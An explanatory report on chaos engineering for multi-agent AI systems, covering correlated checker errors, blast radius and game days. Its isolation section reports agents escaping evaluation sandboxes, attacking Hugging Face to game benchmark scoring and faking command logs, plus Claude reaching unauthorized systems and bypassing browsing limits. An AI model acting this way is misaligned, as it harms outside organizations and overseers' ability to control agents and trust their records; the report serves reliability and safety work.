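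Averaged over the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. Among runs with the same record of testing, noticing and fixing, the difference was only 4 points, so these behaviors statistically account for 84% of the gap. On the news task, they account for only 16% of the gap, which could be due to chance. The researchers assigned the team designs at random but only observed the behaviors, so the 84% doesn't prove that they caused the gap. Agents that test their software may be more careful in other ways too.

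Some remedies were unreliable, including a group chat, mutual review, and telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote down the safety requirements before dividing up the work, and one coder became the safety lead, with authority to change any file. Together, these changes raised the average safety score by 32 points on sepsis, more than closing the gap, and by 8.5 points on news, where the gap was 12. The safety lead alone added 26 points on sepsis but only 1.5 on news, which makes sense if diffusion of responsibility was a smaller part of the problem on news.

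The manager failed to assign anyone to test the finished program, but the fault seems to lie in how the team divided responsibility. The same model did better working alone, and the remedy was to change who was responsible for what. The purchasing company could likewise make the checker responsible for whether an order meets the office's needs and let it stop orders that don't. These results come only from Claude models, so teams built on other models may behave differently.

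### Agents with different owners

In an agent ecosystem, the agents belong to different owners, and no owner controls the whole. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied such groups in 77 scenarios with a shared resource. They compared a coordinator, one agent serving every user, with a team in which each user has a separate agent. The agents in a team could usually message each other, but some teams had no message channel.

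The coordinator did better on average in all four settings. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of them.

| Shared resource | Measure | Team with messages | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' computing budget | Value of finished work, compared with the best possible | 30% | 64% |
| Queue for adding changes to software | Value of changes added, compared with the best feasible plan | 81% | 92% |
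| Clinic calendar | Urgent patient seen on time and displaced patient rebooked | About 70% | About 84% |

In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips. One user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish, and the coordinator honored it about twice as often as the teams did.

When the number of researchers sharing the computing budget rose from 4 to 16, the share of agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10% with Claude Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6-sol. The larger teams also had different jobs and budgets, so team size may not be the only reason.

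At the clinic, some patients' urgent symptoms emerged over several calls. In 80% of the cases where Opus 5 teams failed such a patient, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end. Opus 5 teams also did better without a message channel (81.0%) than with one (69.5%), probably in part because they could still read shared patient notes. Injecting a fault that blocked all messages would therefore have appeared to improve their performance.

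The personal assistants had a timing problem. In 94–99% of the team runs that ended in an order or booking, the agent that placed the order or booking had been sent the special request, but it had the request in view in only 47–67%. Blocking the checkout until the agent had read its messages fixed 73.1% of the runs that Opus 5 teams had previously failed, compared with 45.5% for rerunning them unchanged and 47.4% for letting only a lead agent check out. A lead did help with the computing budget, so the best remedy depends on the setting. Owners who don't control each other's agents may also be unable to agree on a lead.

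In some of these failures, individual agents were also at fault. In more than half of the team runs with personal assistants, Claude agents made claims about a person that their information did not support. Paliskara and colleagues don't establish that these claims caused the poor results, but inventing facts is a fault in the agent itself. The coordinator also had an advantage over separate agents because it saw all the requests.

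Separate ownership can also create new kinds of failure. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) finds that some failures on its list have no counterpart in Cemri and colleagues' list, because they require agents with separate owners, private information or separate computing environments. A company could therefore test its purchasing team thoroughly and still learn little about how the team would deal with vendors' agents.

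### Checkers that make the same mistake

A common-cause failure occurs when several components fail from the same cause, even if no message carries an error between them. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that agents built on the same or similar models can fail simultaneously on the same inputs, which undermines the reliability that companies expect from redundancy. The cause can also lie outside the model. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) points to shared search indexes and tools, which can give very different agents the same faulty evidence.

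Injecting faults one at a time can give false reassurance about these failures. Suppose the company adds two more checkers, and the majority decides whether to approve an order. A tester makes one checker approve a bad order, and the other two outvote it. The same happens with each of the other checkers, so the team passes every test. But if all three checkers run on the same model and misread a vendor's price list in the same way, they will all vote for the wrong decision.

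Different models also make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analyzed models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company were more likely to agree on a wrong answer. More accurate models were also more likely to agree, even when they came from different companies.

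Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were logically related, and counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority of 100 people. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that the models err on exactly the same questions. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

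effective votes = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)

For nine judges, this gives 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. If the models' errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions. People often disagreed about these questions too, so some of the errors are debatable. The models are also no longer current.

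*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) is a more recent study that uses legal questions, which have clearer right answers. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the vote didn't always select it.

### The arithmetic of a majority vote

Suppose each of the three checkers wrongly approves 10% of bad orders. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two of them err is

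3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

so the vote approves 2.8% of bad orders.

Now suppose that 30% of each checker's errors come from a cause shared by all three, such as a blind spot in their common model. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, use a method from reliability engineering for this situation. The shared cause makes all three checkers fail on 0.3 × 10% = 3% of bad orders. On the other 97%, each checker errs independently with probability

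(0.10 − 0.03) ÷ (1 − 0.03) = 0.072

The chance that at least two of the three err is then about 1.5%. The total is 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.015, or about 4.4%.

Adding more checkers helps much less when their errors share a cause. With nine checkers, the rate would fall to 0.09% if errors were independent, but it stays at 3.0% because of the shared cause. Assuming independence would understate the risk by a factor of 1.6 with three checkers and more than 30 with nine.

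A 30% share corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28 between two checkers' errors, which is less than Kohli measured, so it isn't especially pessimistic. If a shared cause of this kind produced a correlation of 0.39, the three checkers would approve 5.2% of bad orders.

Even with the shared cause, 4.4% is better than one checker's 10%. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) reports a similar benefit from repeating a famous 1986 experiment in which 27 people independently wrote the same missile-defense program. This time, AI agents wrote 48 versions, using various models and three programming languages. On a million test inputs, two or more versions failed together 429 times, compared with an expected 115 if they had failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, which every agent had received.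 Still, taking a majority vote among groups of three versions cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

Voting is most helpful when nobody knows which agent is best. Tunctürk and colleagues had three models extract hazard warnings from web pages about chemicals. The vote failed in 1 of 90 runs, while the individual models failed in 0 of 90, 7 of 87 and 30 of 90. Voting protected against the worst model but didn't beat the best one. The experiment covered only nine chemicals, so it can't show much about small differences.

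Using different models is less of a remedy than it seems. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, trained simple classifiers to read from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true. With one kind of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. How often two checkers accept the same false claim depends on their accuracy as well as the correlation:

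both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation. A less accurate checker from another family can therefore make matters worse.

Correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often a whole group fails together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this and gives an example with 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 math problems (5.2%), whereas a calculation from the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%.

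### Changing conditions as well as breaking parts

Chaos experiments don't have to break anything. One principle of chaos engineering is to vary real-world events, and the runaway shutdown in the O'Reilly book begins with a burst of ordinary requests. The company could keep the same hypothesis about steady state and double the number of requests, add agents, tell the buyer that speed matters most, or move all four agents to a new version of their model.

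This reply works well for many interaction failures. A company could expand its team from 4 agents to 16 while keeping the jobs the same, to see whether agents stopped taking part. Reducing the shared budget would show whether they still did the most valuable work first. Srinivasan and colleagues in effect used this method when they gave the same task to a team and a single agent. They also varied the incentives by asking for consulting proposals with either neutral or business-first instructions. With the business-first instructions, teams of Opus 4.7 agents scored 0.8 to 1.0 points lower than a single agent on a seven-point ethics scale.

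Experiments will miss some interaction failures because nobody thinks to vary the right condition. If four agents order chairs for an office and none of them asks about the desks, the chairs may be too tall, and changing the load or adding copies of the same agents would not change that result. An experimenter would find the problem by comparing the team with a single agent that asked about the desks, or by checking the delivered chairs against what the office needed.

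The reply only partly works for common causes. Experimenters can inject the same error into all three checkers at once, as Yu and colleagues did with shared inputs, to learn how much damage a joint failure does, but this doesn't measure how often joint failures happen naturally. The company could estimate that by giving the checkers a large set of orders with known answers and counting how often at least two are wrong on the same order. Repeating the count with one checker's model replaced would show whether the mix of models matters.

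Replacing one model with another cannot expose a mistake that all the available models make, because the result will be wrong before and after the change. If another language model judges the runs, it may make the same mistake and count failed runs as successes. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges rated less accurate models too highly, partly because they marked wrong answers as correct when they would have given the same answers themselves.

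Answers from outside the models are the best protection against shared errors, but Gorbett and colleagues describe a check that works without them. A tester asks two models separately whether Northfield is cheaper than Harlow for 200 chairs and whether Harlow is cheaper than Northfield. Both claims can't be true, so if both models accept both, they share an error. In Gorbett and colleagues' experiments, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and the check alone could prove at least 11% false. It misses cases where both models consistently pick the wrong vendor as cheaper.

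## Blast radius: limiting the harm an experiment can do

If the company gives all three of its checkers the same error, they may approve some bad orders. In a test environment no vendor receives those orders, but in the live system vendors will ship the goods and send invoices. The experiment's blast radius, meaning the users, data, money or systems it could harm, is therefore much larger in the live system.

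Blast radius depends on what the agents can reach outside the team, whereas propagation is how far an error spreads within it. An error that misleads all four agents in a sandbox with imaginary vendors has propagated fully, but its blast radius is close to zero. If the buyer can make payments, an error that never reaches the other agents could still cost the company its whole furniture budget.

The term also refers to possible harm, so an experiment that goes perfectly can still have a large blast radius. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) uses it differently, for how much an agent's results shift after someone changes the agent. Three changes scored between 0.24 and 0.28 on a set of 50 airline tasks, while running the unchanged agent twice scored 0.08. These scores are measured after the change, whereas chaos engineers set their limits before an experiment starts.

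### How Netflix exposes 1% of its users

*Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) describes how Netflix's Chaos Automation Platform can make the bookmarks service fail for only a small fraction of real customers.

1. An engineer chooses the fault, here failed calls to the bookmarks service, and a service to watch, here the one that makes those calls. In their example, it runs on 180 servers.
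2. The platform creates two small copies of the watched service, with two servers each. The copies have the same settings as the original but different names, so they receive no traffic yet.
3. The platform starts a program that counts successful and failed video starts in each group and reports every second. Netflix's usual monitoring data is about five minutes old, which is too slow for an emergency stop.
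4. The platform randomly assigns 1% of users to the treatment group and another 1% to the control group. The gateway that receives all requests adds a label to every request from these users, which sends it to their group's own servers.
5. Requests from the treatment group get a second label, which makes any call to the bookmarks service return an error. The labels travel with a request from service to service, so the fault follows these users and nobody else.
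6. At the end, the platform stops adding labels, shuts down the copies and compares the two groups statistically. If it detects too much harm to customers along the way, it stops early.

The separate servers let engineers compare machine health as well as user experience. They also keep side effects from spreading. In one experiment, Netflix added about 900 milliseconds to certain calls, and the delayed calls tied up every available worker on the affected servers. For a while those servers gave only fallback answers, which on shared servers would probably have affected customers outside the experiment.

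The platform also runs experiments only on weekdays between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m., when engineers are around to help. Together, the experiments running at any one time can affect at most 5% of the traffic in any of Netflix's three regions. No experiment may run during a failover, when engineers move traffic out of a troubled region, because the other regions are then handling an unusual number of requests. The program that automatically designs experiments skips any fault it classifies as unsafe, for example because the service has no fallback.

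These limits make some problems harder to find. If a fault breaks playback only on one uncommon brand of television, the total number of video starts barely changes. Netflix could include more of those televisions in the experiment, but Basiri and colleagues were reluctant to put more of the risk on their owners. The emergency stop has a similar weakness. A single device that fails repeatedly can produce a burst of errors, so they had to substantially raise the error threshold that triggers the stop.

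### Twenty orders a minute

Suppose a much larger company uses the same four-agent design and places 20 orders a minute. It injects a fault that turns out to ruin every order it touches, and somebody notices after five minutes. If the fault affects every order, 5 × 20 = 100 orders go wrong, but if it affects only 1% of them, the expected number is one.

The comparison assumes that detection takes five minutes in both cases. This favors the smaller experiment, because at 1% exposure there is a 37% chance that no order encounters the fault in the first five minutes, which would leave nothing to detect.

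Low exposure is also less helpful when the fault does only slight damage. A fall in the success rate from 92% to 87% still takes about 590 orders per group to detect. A company that splits its orders evenly between the two groups gets that many in an hour. With 1% of orders in each group, it needs 49 hours, or more than six working days on Netflix's schedule. About 30 extra orders fail either way, so the 1% limit protects the company if the fault does more damage than expected, but it doesn't reduce the number of orders lost in measuring a small effect.

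The smaller company can't use a percentage limit because it gets only 40 requests a day. A 1% limit would allow one request into the experiment every two and a half days, so collecting 590 would take about four years.

The number of orders is also a poor measure of harm, because one order may be for a box of pens and the next for 200 chairs. The company could restrict the experiment to orders under $500, so that 100 bad orders would cost it at most $50,000.

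### What stopping the experiment doesn't undo

Netflix's emergency stop works well because a failed video start has little lasting effect. Once the labels disappear, the viewer can press play again. But an agent's action can have effects that last much longer.

Suppose a false price leads the purchasing team to accept Harlow's offer by email, pay a deposit, and save a note in its shared memory that Harlow is the cheapest chair vendor. Turning off the injector prevents more false prices, but Harlow still has the email and the deposit. The note may be the worst of the three, because the researcher could read it next month and not ask Northfield for a quote.

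The note can also carry the fault into the control group. Netflix's labels follow a request, but a note in shared memory can remain after the request that produced it has ended. If an agent reads the note while working on an order in the control group, the fault reaches that order too. The experiment then does more damage, but understates it because the two groups look more alike than they should. The company could prevent this by giving each group its own memory, as Netflix gives each group its own servers.

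Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have a full record of that state. Whoever is responsible for the action must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help. Outsiders must not have seen, received or acted on the change. The note can meet all three conditions if the company saved a copy of the memory first. The deposit fails the second because only Harlow can refund it, and the email fails the third once it arrives.

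Irreversible tools are common. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 agent tools into five classes by reversibility, the lowest of which covers actions that only read information. Of the 203 tools above that class, they placed 115 in the least reversible one. These labels are drafts and may well be too optimistic. When one of the two researchers reviewed 148 of the tools with an AI's help, 75 kept their original rating and 67 were rated less reversible.

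Even a successful restoration can do harm. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests with files, restoring a saved copy recovered the original text but erased whatever a colleague had added since the agent's edit. Merging the versions preserved the colleague's work if it was in a separate paragraph, but if the edits overlapped, the software left the conflict for someone to resolve. A company that resets its agents' memory after an experiment could likewise delete a week of genuine notes about vendors.

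If the agents can revise their instructions, the reset has to cover those too. In *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, restoring a saved copy of an agent's old prompt brought back its earlier behavior, but asking a model to undo the change without showing it the old prompt did not.

Recovery also requires knowing which actions to reverse. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memories over long periods, distinguishes between undoing a stored fact, a half-finished task, and an outside effect such as a payment. It finds that undoing outside effects is the rarest, and points out that all three require a record, made when the agent acted, of what the action was based on. The purchasing company should therefore mark every order, email and note from a faulted run, so that no one has to search for the damage afterwards.

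Some of Netflix's other limits suit agents better than others. Netflix bans experiments during a failover, and a company can likewise avoid experimenting on a team of agents that is already coping with a real outage. Restricting experiments to office hours helps only if the agents' tasks end before people go home, and a negotiation with a vendor can run for days. Collecting data every second helps little when the first sign of trouble is a delivery of the wrong chairs three weeks later, so the company needs an earlier signal, such as an automatic comparison of each order with the vendor's published price.

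### Three assumptions that payments break

Engineers who run payment systems had to deal with lasting effects before agents became a concern. According to InfoQ's *Implementing Chaos Engineering in Financial Payment Systems*, ordinary chaos experiments assume that engineers can stop an experiment cleanly, define its blast radius in advance, and run it freely in production, and payments violate all three assumptions.

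An experiment can't always be stopped cleanly. In one system, a nightly job settled about 50,000 transactions in 75 seconds. Engineers simulated the loss of its machine 58 seconds into the job, which left 14,000 transactions in doubt. The company's database listed them as started, but the clearing house had no record of them. The recovery software could handle only transactions that had finished or never begun, so the operations team spent six hours sorting these out by hand.

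Engineers can limit the harm in advance, but they can't do it by counting machines, because an experiment on a small fraction of the machines can put thousands of transactions at risk if one of them handles settlement. Estimates based on a system's settings can also be wrong. In one experiment, engineers expected from a setting that traffic would stop flowing to a dead machine within 60 seconds, but it took 93. At 400 transactions a second, that meant about 37,000 misdirected requests instead of the expected 24,000.

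InfoQ recommends choosing targets by risk, starting with low-risk components such as those that write audit records. The purchasing company could start with the planner's progress reports to staff and leave the buyer until last. It could also give the buyer a separate bank account containing $2,000, so that the bank would limit payments whatever the agents did. The account wouldn't limit what the agents could promise, though. An email accepting a $30,000 offer may commit the company to the full amount.

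The objection to using production is the weakest of the three. Payment companies need formal approval before they deliberately degrade a live system, but they can get it. Siqueira and Marques (2026), in *Executing Chaos Engineering in Production at a Critical Financial Institution*, describe live experiments at Bradesco, a bank whose systems process thousands of transactions a second. The program exposed ten hidden vulnerabilities, and the average time to detect a problem fell by 73%. The program also included better monitoring, which may explain some of the faster detection.

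Payment engineers also disagree with Netflix about timing. Netflix experiments while its engineers are at work, whereas InfoQ recommends testing backup payment services between 3 and 5 a.m., when the fewest transactions are at risk. Experimenting during working hours makes sense if people can repair the damage quickly, but if payments can't be reversed once they go out, it is better to experiment when there are fewer of them.

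### When isolation fails

A sandbox is the simplest way to limit the blast radius, provided that the agents stay in it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their sandboxes during a cybersecurity evaluation. The sandboxes were meant to isolate the test from the outside world, as they would be in a chaos experiment.

The evaluation used ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents have to exploit a software flaw to retrieve hidden data. Starting on July 8, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organization METR, found that about 1,200 of them communicated on an unauthorized message board. By July 13 they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.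 The agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the benchmark's scoring worked, so that they could trick it into passing them.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Between July 13 and 19, they also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. According to the report, OpenAI's customer data and products were unaffected.

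OpenAI had limited what each agent could reach, but the sandboxes shared an internal service, so the agents could work together. METR found that together they reached milestones that none could have reached alone. The blast radius of a thousand connected agents can therefore be much larger than a thousand times that of one agent, and testing a single sandbox won't reveal this.

Impossible tasks contributed too. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board. Fault injection can create the same risk because it makes tasks impossible on purpose. If the researcher's price lookup fails permanently, a persistent agent may start looking for prices in places it shouldn't. An experiment should give agents an acceptable way to give up, such as reporting that the lookup is broken, and its safety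 invariants should cover what agents do if they keep trying instead.

Detection was slow. An OpenAI team had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. Repairs in early July happened to wipe the board, but the people leading the repairs did not understand what the board was, and the evaluations resumed. The alert that led to a full investigation came on July 19, eleven days after the agents rebuilt the board. If the larger purchasing company took eleven days to notice a fault, about 3,200 orders would go wrong even at 1% exposure.

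METR's findings have limits. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts, which were so long that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The data also lacked a small fraction of the relevant activity. One of the investigators, Greenblatt (2026), adds in a summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that their agreement with OpenAI excluded from the investigation the effectiveness of its safeguards and the full extent of the security breach.

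The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, the agent ran one command and made it look as though it had run another. The cases the investigators saw were small trials and easy to spot, but anyone who relies on agents' logs to determine how far an experiment's effects spread should keep a second record that the agents can't alter.

OpenAI paused some of its training runs, began building more isolated sandboxes and restricted internet access further. It now requires automated monitoring of the models' reasoning whenever it trains or evaluates its more capable models with tools. Its monitors had not been running on the July evaluation, and OpenAI estimates that its current ones would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. After the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity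 unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Pausing by default is also sensible for chaos experiments, though 30 minutes may be too long to wait. At 20 orders a minute, an experiment could affect another 600 orders in that time with the whole team exposed, or 6 with 1% exposed.

### Tests that reached real websites

Isolation can also fail because someone misconfigures it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four evaluations in which Claude gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet.

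Fortune (2026) reports that in one of these cases, a software package from the test was publicly available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. Removing the package could prevent further installations, but the existing ones had already given Claude access to a security company's credentials. None of the affected organizations had noticed an intrusion before Anthropic told them. Anthropic missed one incident from January until August because its first search had overlooked some transcripts from tests with internet access. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

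In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases, some on federal, state and local government websites. Claude had exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data behind a fee or an access token, and got around the limits of its own browsing tool. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found so far had minimal impact, and it notified the agencies. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

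Anthropic has also changed how it stops a test. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that watches for attempts to probe or escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. Netflix's emergency stop reacts after some customers have had trouble, which is acceptable when the trouble is a video that won't start. For payments and emails, the purchasing company needs a stop that blocks the action before it happens, as Anthropic's does.

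### Simulation or production

Unlike Netflix, the purchasing company can easily copy its own system, because the team consists of four sets of instructions, some models and a few tools. It can't copy its vendors, bank or staff, so the case for live experiments is strongest for faults that involve them. The case is much weaker for a fault such as a message that gets cut off between two agents.

The company can choose among four methods, which differ in how much of the outside world they include.

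| Method | What happens | What it can't reveal | Blast radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The agents deal with invented vendors and a pretend bank | How real vendors and staff would react | Near zero, if the sandbox holds |
| Replay | Software feeds recorded messages and tool results through the system | What would have happened after a different choice | Near zero |
| Shadow running | A second team receives copies of real requests, but its orders go nowhere | How vendors would respond to its orders | Small, if it can't act on outside systems |
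| Limited live trial | A few real orders encounter the fault | Rare failures | Whatever the limits allow |

An advantage of a simulation is that testers can reset it. *Revisable by Design* (2026) notes that an agent's context can be rolled back by truncating it, but changes to the outside world are only partly reversible. In a simulation, the outside world is also data, so testers can restore it too. *AgentRewind* (2026) returns both the agent and its environment to an earlier checkpoint but lets the agent keep information from its previous attempts. That information helps an agent finish a job, but a chaos experiment would need to erase it so that the agent doesn't remember the fault when it meets it again.

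Replay is well suited to testing the ordinary software around agents. Waghmare and Sufi used 2,158 recorded runs to test a gate that requires a person to approve risky actions. The gate would have required approval in all 29 runs where an attack had succeeded and they could identify the harmful action. A simpler rule, based on whether an action reads or writes data, would have required it in 18. The gate's 11 additional catches all depended on treating web browsing as a way for data to leak out. On 1,209 harmless runs, the gate would have required approval 1,904 times and the simpler rule 1,895 times. The recordings can't show whether the agents would have stopped after a refusal or looked for a way around it.

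Shadow running uses real requests, which tend to be more varied than invented ones. InfoQ describes a similar method, in which a full copy of a payment system handled simulated traffic at the real rate. When engineers stopped one backup machine in the live system at 3 a.m., the other machines took over just as they had in the copy. This is some reason to trust the copy for that fault, though InfoQ warns that real traffic is less regular and may expose problems the copy misses. The researcher in a shadow purchasing team still visits real vendors' websites, and Anthropic's October cases show that an agent with web access can do more than read. Saved copies of the vendors' pages would be safer.

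InfoQ's engineers moved to production in stages, from the copy to live services outside the payment path, then to backup services, and finally to the main ones. Most teams take six to twelve months to get that far. The purchasing company could follow a similar order, and it could test many of its faults entirely in simulation. A live trial is worth the risk for a question such as whether Harlow's ordering system rejects an order at the wrong price, and the company could first ask Harlow for a test account.

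In the remaining live trials, delaying each order before it goes out would limit harm more than lowering the percentage would. If detection takes five minutes and the company holds every order for ten, it can cancel the bad ones before any vendor sees them. Ten minutes is a small part of the two hours that its steady state allows. The check has to work on held orders, for example by comparing them with vendors' published prices, because vendors can't complain about orders they haven't received.

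## Game days: rehearsing failures with people and agents

Holding each order for ten minutes helps only if somebody spots a bad one in that time and knows how to cancel it. A game day tests whether people can do both. It is a scheduled exercise in which some colleagues cause a failure on purpose and others respond with the alarms, tools and procedures they would use in a real emergency.

An automated chaos experiment tests whether the software keeps working. When Netflix makes its bookmarks service fail for 1% of users, the best result is that videos still start and nobody has to intervene. On a game day, that result would leave people with nothing to respond to, so organizers pick a failure that gets past the automatic defenses or switch some of those defenses off.

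A game day also differs from a tabletop exercise, in which people talk through an imaginary failure. Talking may reveal that two managers each expect the other to call the bank, but not that the bank's emergency number is out of date.

### Earthquakes and zombies

Jesse Robbins, a trained firefighter, created GameDay at Amazon. USENIX's *GameDay*, a summary of a talk by Robbins, describes it as large-scale fault injection across critical systems, meant to make them better at adapting to change. Robbins told staff months ahead that a data center would go down, but not which one or exactly when, and then cut the power to one.

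Google began its own program, Disaster Recovery Testing (DiRT), in 2006. According to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*, it grew out of role-playing exercises among the engineers who keep Google's services running. In an early exercise, the scenario was that zombies had taken over a data center. Claburn (2013), in *Google Vs. Zombies*, quotes Kripa Krishnan, a program manager at Google, explaining that zombies go after people, which makes the exercise "more of a people problem".

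Krishnan's own account, *Weathering the Unexpected*, describes a later exercise that simulated an earthquake near Google's headquarters. The testers took down a data center in the area. Some teams responded by moving their services onto their own workstations, but this failed because the testers also disconnected the headquarters, which was close to the simulated earthquake. The outage also broke the login systems, which locked most teams out of their workstations anyway.

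Google's system for tracking internal approvals moved successfully to another site, so an automated test of the software would have passed. But the system was useless there because everyone who could approve anything important or appoint other approvers was at the disconnected headquarters.

The emergency communications plan had similar trouble. In the first exercise, only one person found the plan and joined the right conference call. In the next, more than 100 people found it, and Google learned that the call could hold only 40 callers.

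These exercises are expensive. DiRT occupies hundreds of people for several days and has caused accidental outages and sometimes lost revenue. Google requires a plan for reversing each test, and a command center monitors all tests in progress. Teams can skip a test that their service is already known to fail, but they can't skip one because they are sure the service would pass.

Krishnan helped run the program, and the evidence consists of stories from that one company. The stories are still persuasive about the particular problems, since Google probably wouldn't have learned about the 40-person limit any other way before a real disaster. They are weaker evidence of how people will perform under pressure. John Allspaw, who ran game days at the online marketplace Etsy, cautioned on the blog Kitchen Soap (2011) that drills don't impose the mental load of a real failure.

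### A game day for the purchasing team

Suppose the company builds a game day around the fault that ruined its chair order. For three hours, software cuts the last sentence from any quote whose price depends on a condition, such as a minimum quantity. The agents work in a copy of the system with invented vendors, so no real money is spent. The people use their normal dashboards, chat channels and phone numbers.

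The company assigns four roles:

- **Organizer:** chooses the fault, starts it and can turn it off.
- **Responders:** the engineer on duty and the purchasing manager, who would handle a real problem.
- **Observer:** writes down who noticed what, when they noticed it, and what they believed at the time.
- **Vendor:** a colleague from finance who plays Harlow's sales desk, answers the phone and eventually sends an invoice for $30,000.

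The engineer who built the purchasing team does not take part in the game day. Google keeps key experts and leaders out of its exercises because they may be unreachable during a real failure, for example on a plane.

Any participant may stop the exercise by saying an agreed phrase. The organizer must stop it if a real emergency begins or if an agent reaches anything outside the copy. Automatic stopping rules also apply, as in any other experiment.

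Staff know which week the exercise is, but not the hour or the fault. They also know how to recognize messages that belong to the exercise, so they don't neglect a real problem to work on a pretend one. Even this much warning will make them more alert, so they will probably notice the fault sooner than they would in an ordinary week.

tianpan.co's *Game Days for Agents*, a blog post that offers ideas and no results, suggests other scenarios. The organizer could secretly switch the agents to a weaker model and see whether anyone notices. Or the organizer could plant a false fact in the agents' memory and ask the responders to find every answer it influenced. The post advises using one kind of fault per game day, because with several at once nobody can tell which one caused which mistake.

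### Four clocks

The observer's notes yield four times, all measured from the moment the fault begins. The numbers here are invented.

| Measure | The clock stops when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detection | Someone realizes that something is wrong | 47 minutes |
| Time to containment | The fault can do no more damage | 83 minutes |
| Time to correct diagnosis | Someone identifies the fault and its location | 100 minutes |
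| Time to restoration | Steady state has returned and the damage is repaired | 150 minutes |

In this example, a clerk questions a price after 47 minutes. The engineer wrongly concludes that Harlow has changed its prices, but pauses the buyer at 80 minutes anyway. Two orders still go out over the next three minutes, because the pause button blocks new orders but not those already in progress. The tianpan.co post recommends checking for this problem. The engineer finds the missing sentences only later, by comparing the researcher's messages with what the buyer received.

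Containment came before diagnosis, which is often the right order because the damage depends mainly on how long the fault can keep acting. At five requests an hour, about seven would have reached the team in 83 minutes. Restoration takes longest because it includes correcting the bad orders and deleting the shared-memory note that lists Harlow as the cheapest vendor.

These times depend partly on judgment. Allspaw argues in a talk that "mean time to" figures are negotiated, and that their trend shows nothing about learning or prevention. In the example, the clerk raised the problem at 47 minutes, but perhaps the engineer didn't take it seriously until 60. Either time could count as detection, so the company should agree on definitions before the exercise. Each exercise also produces only one value for each time, so if detection takes 30 minutes at the next game day, that may be because the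 fault was easier to see.

Soon after the exercise, the participants reconstruct the timeline from the observer's notes and the system's records, and ask why each decision seemed reasonable at the time. The purpose of this review is to explain any delay, which is usually more useful than knowing how long it lasted. The engineer suspected Harlow because the buyer's draft contained a complete and plausible price, so the company might add the vendor's original quote to the dashboard. Krishnan advises fixing the error without reprimanding anyone, and warns that the tests have almost no value if nobody repairs what they expose. Each repair therefore needs an owner and a deadline, and the company should later run the same fault again.

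### How well language models diagnose a fault

The engineer in the example took 53 minutes to diagnose the problem after noticing it. A language model could read the records much faster. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model would reach the right answer.

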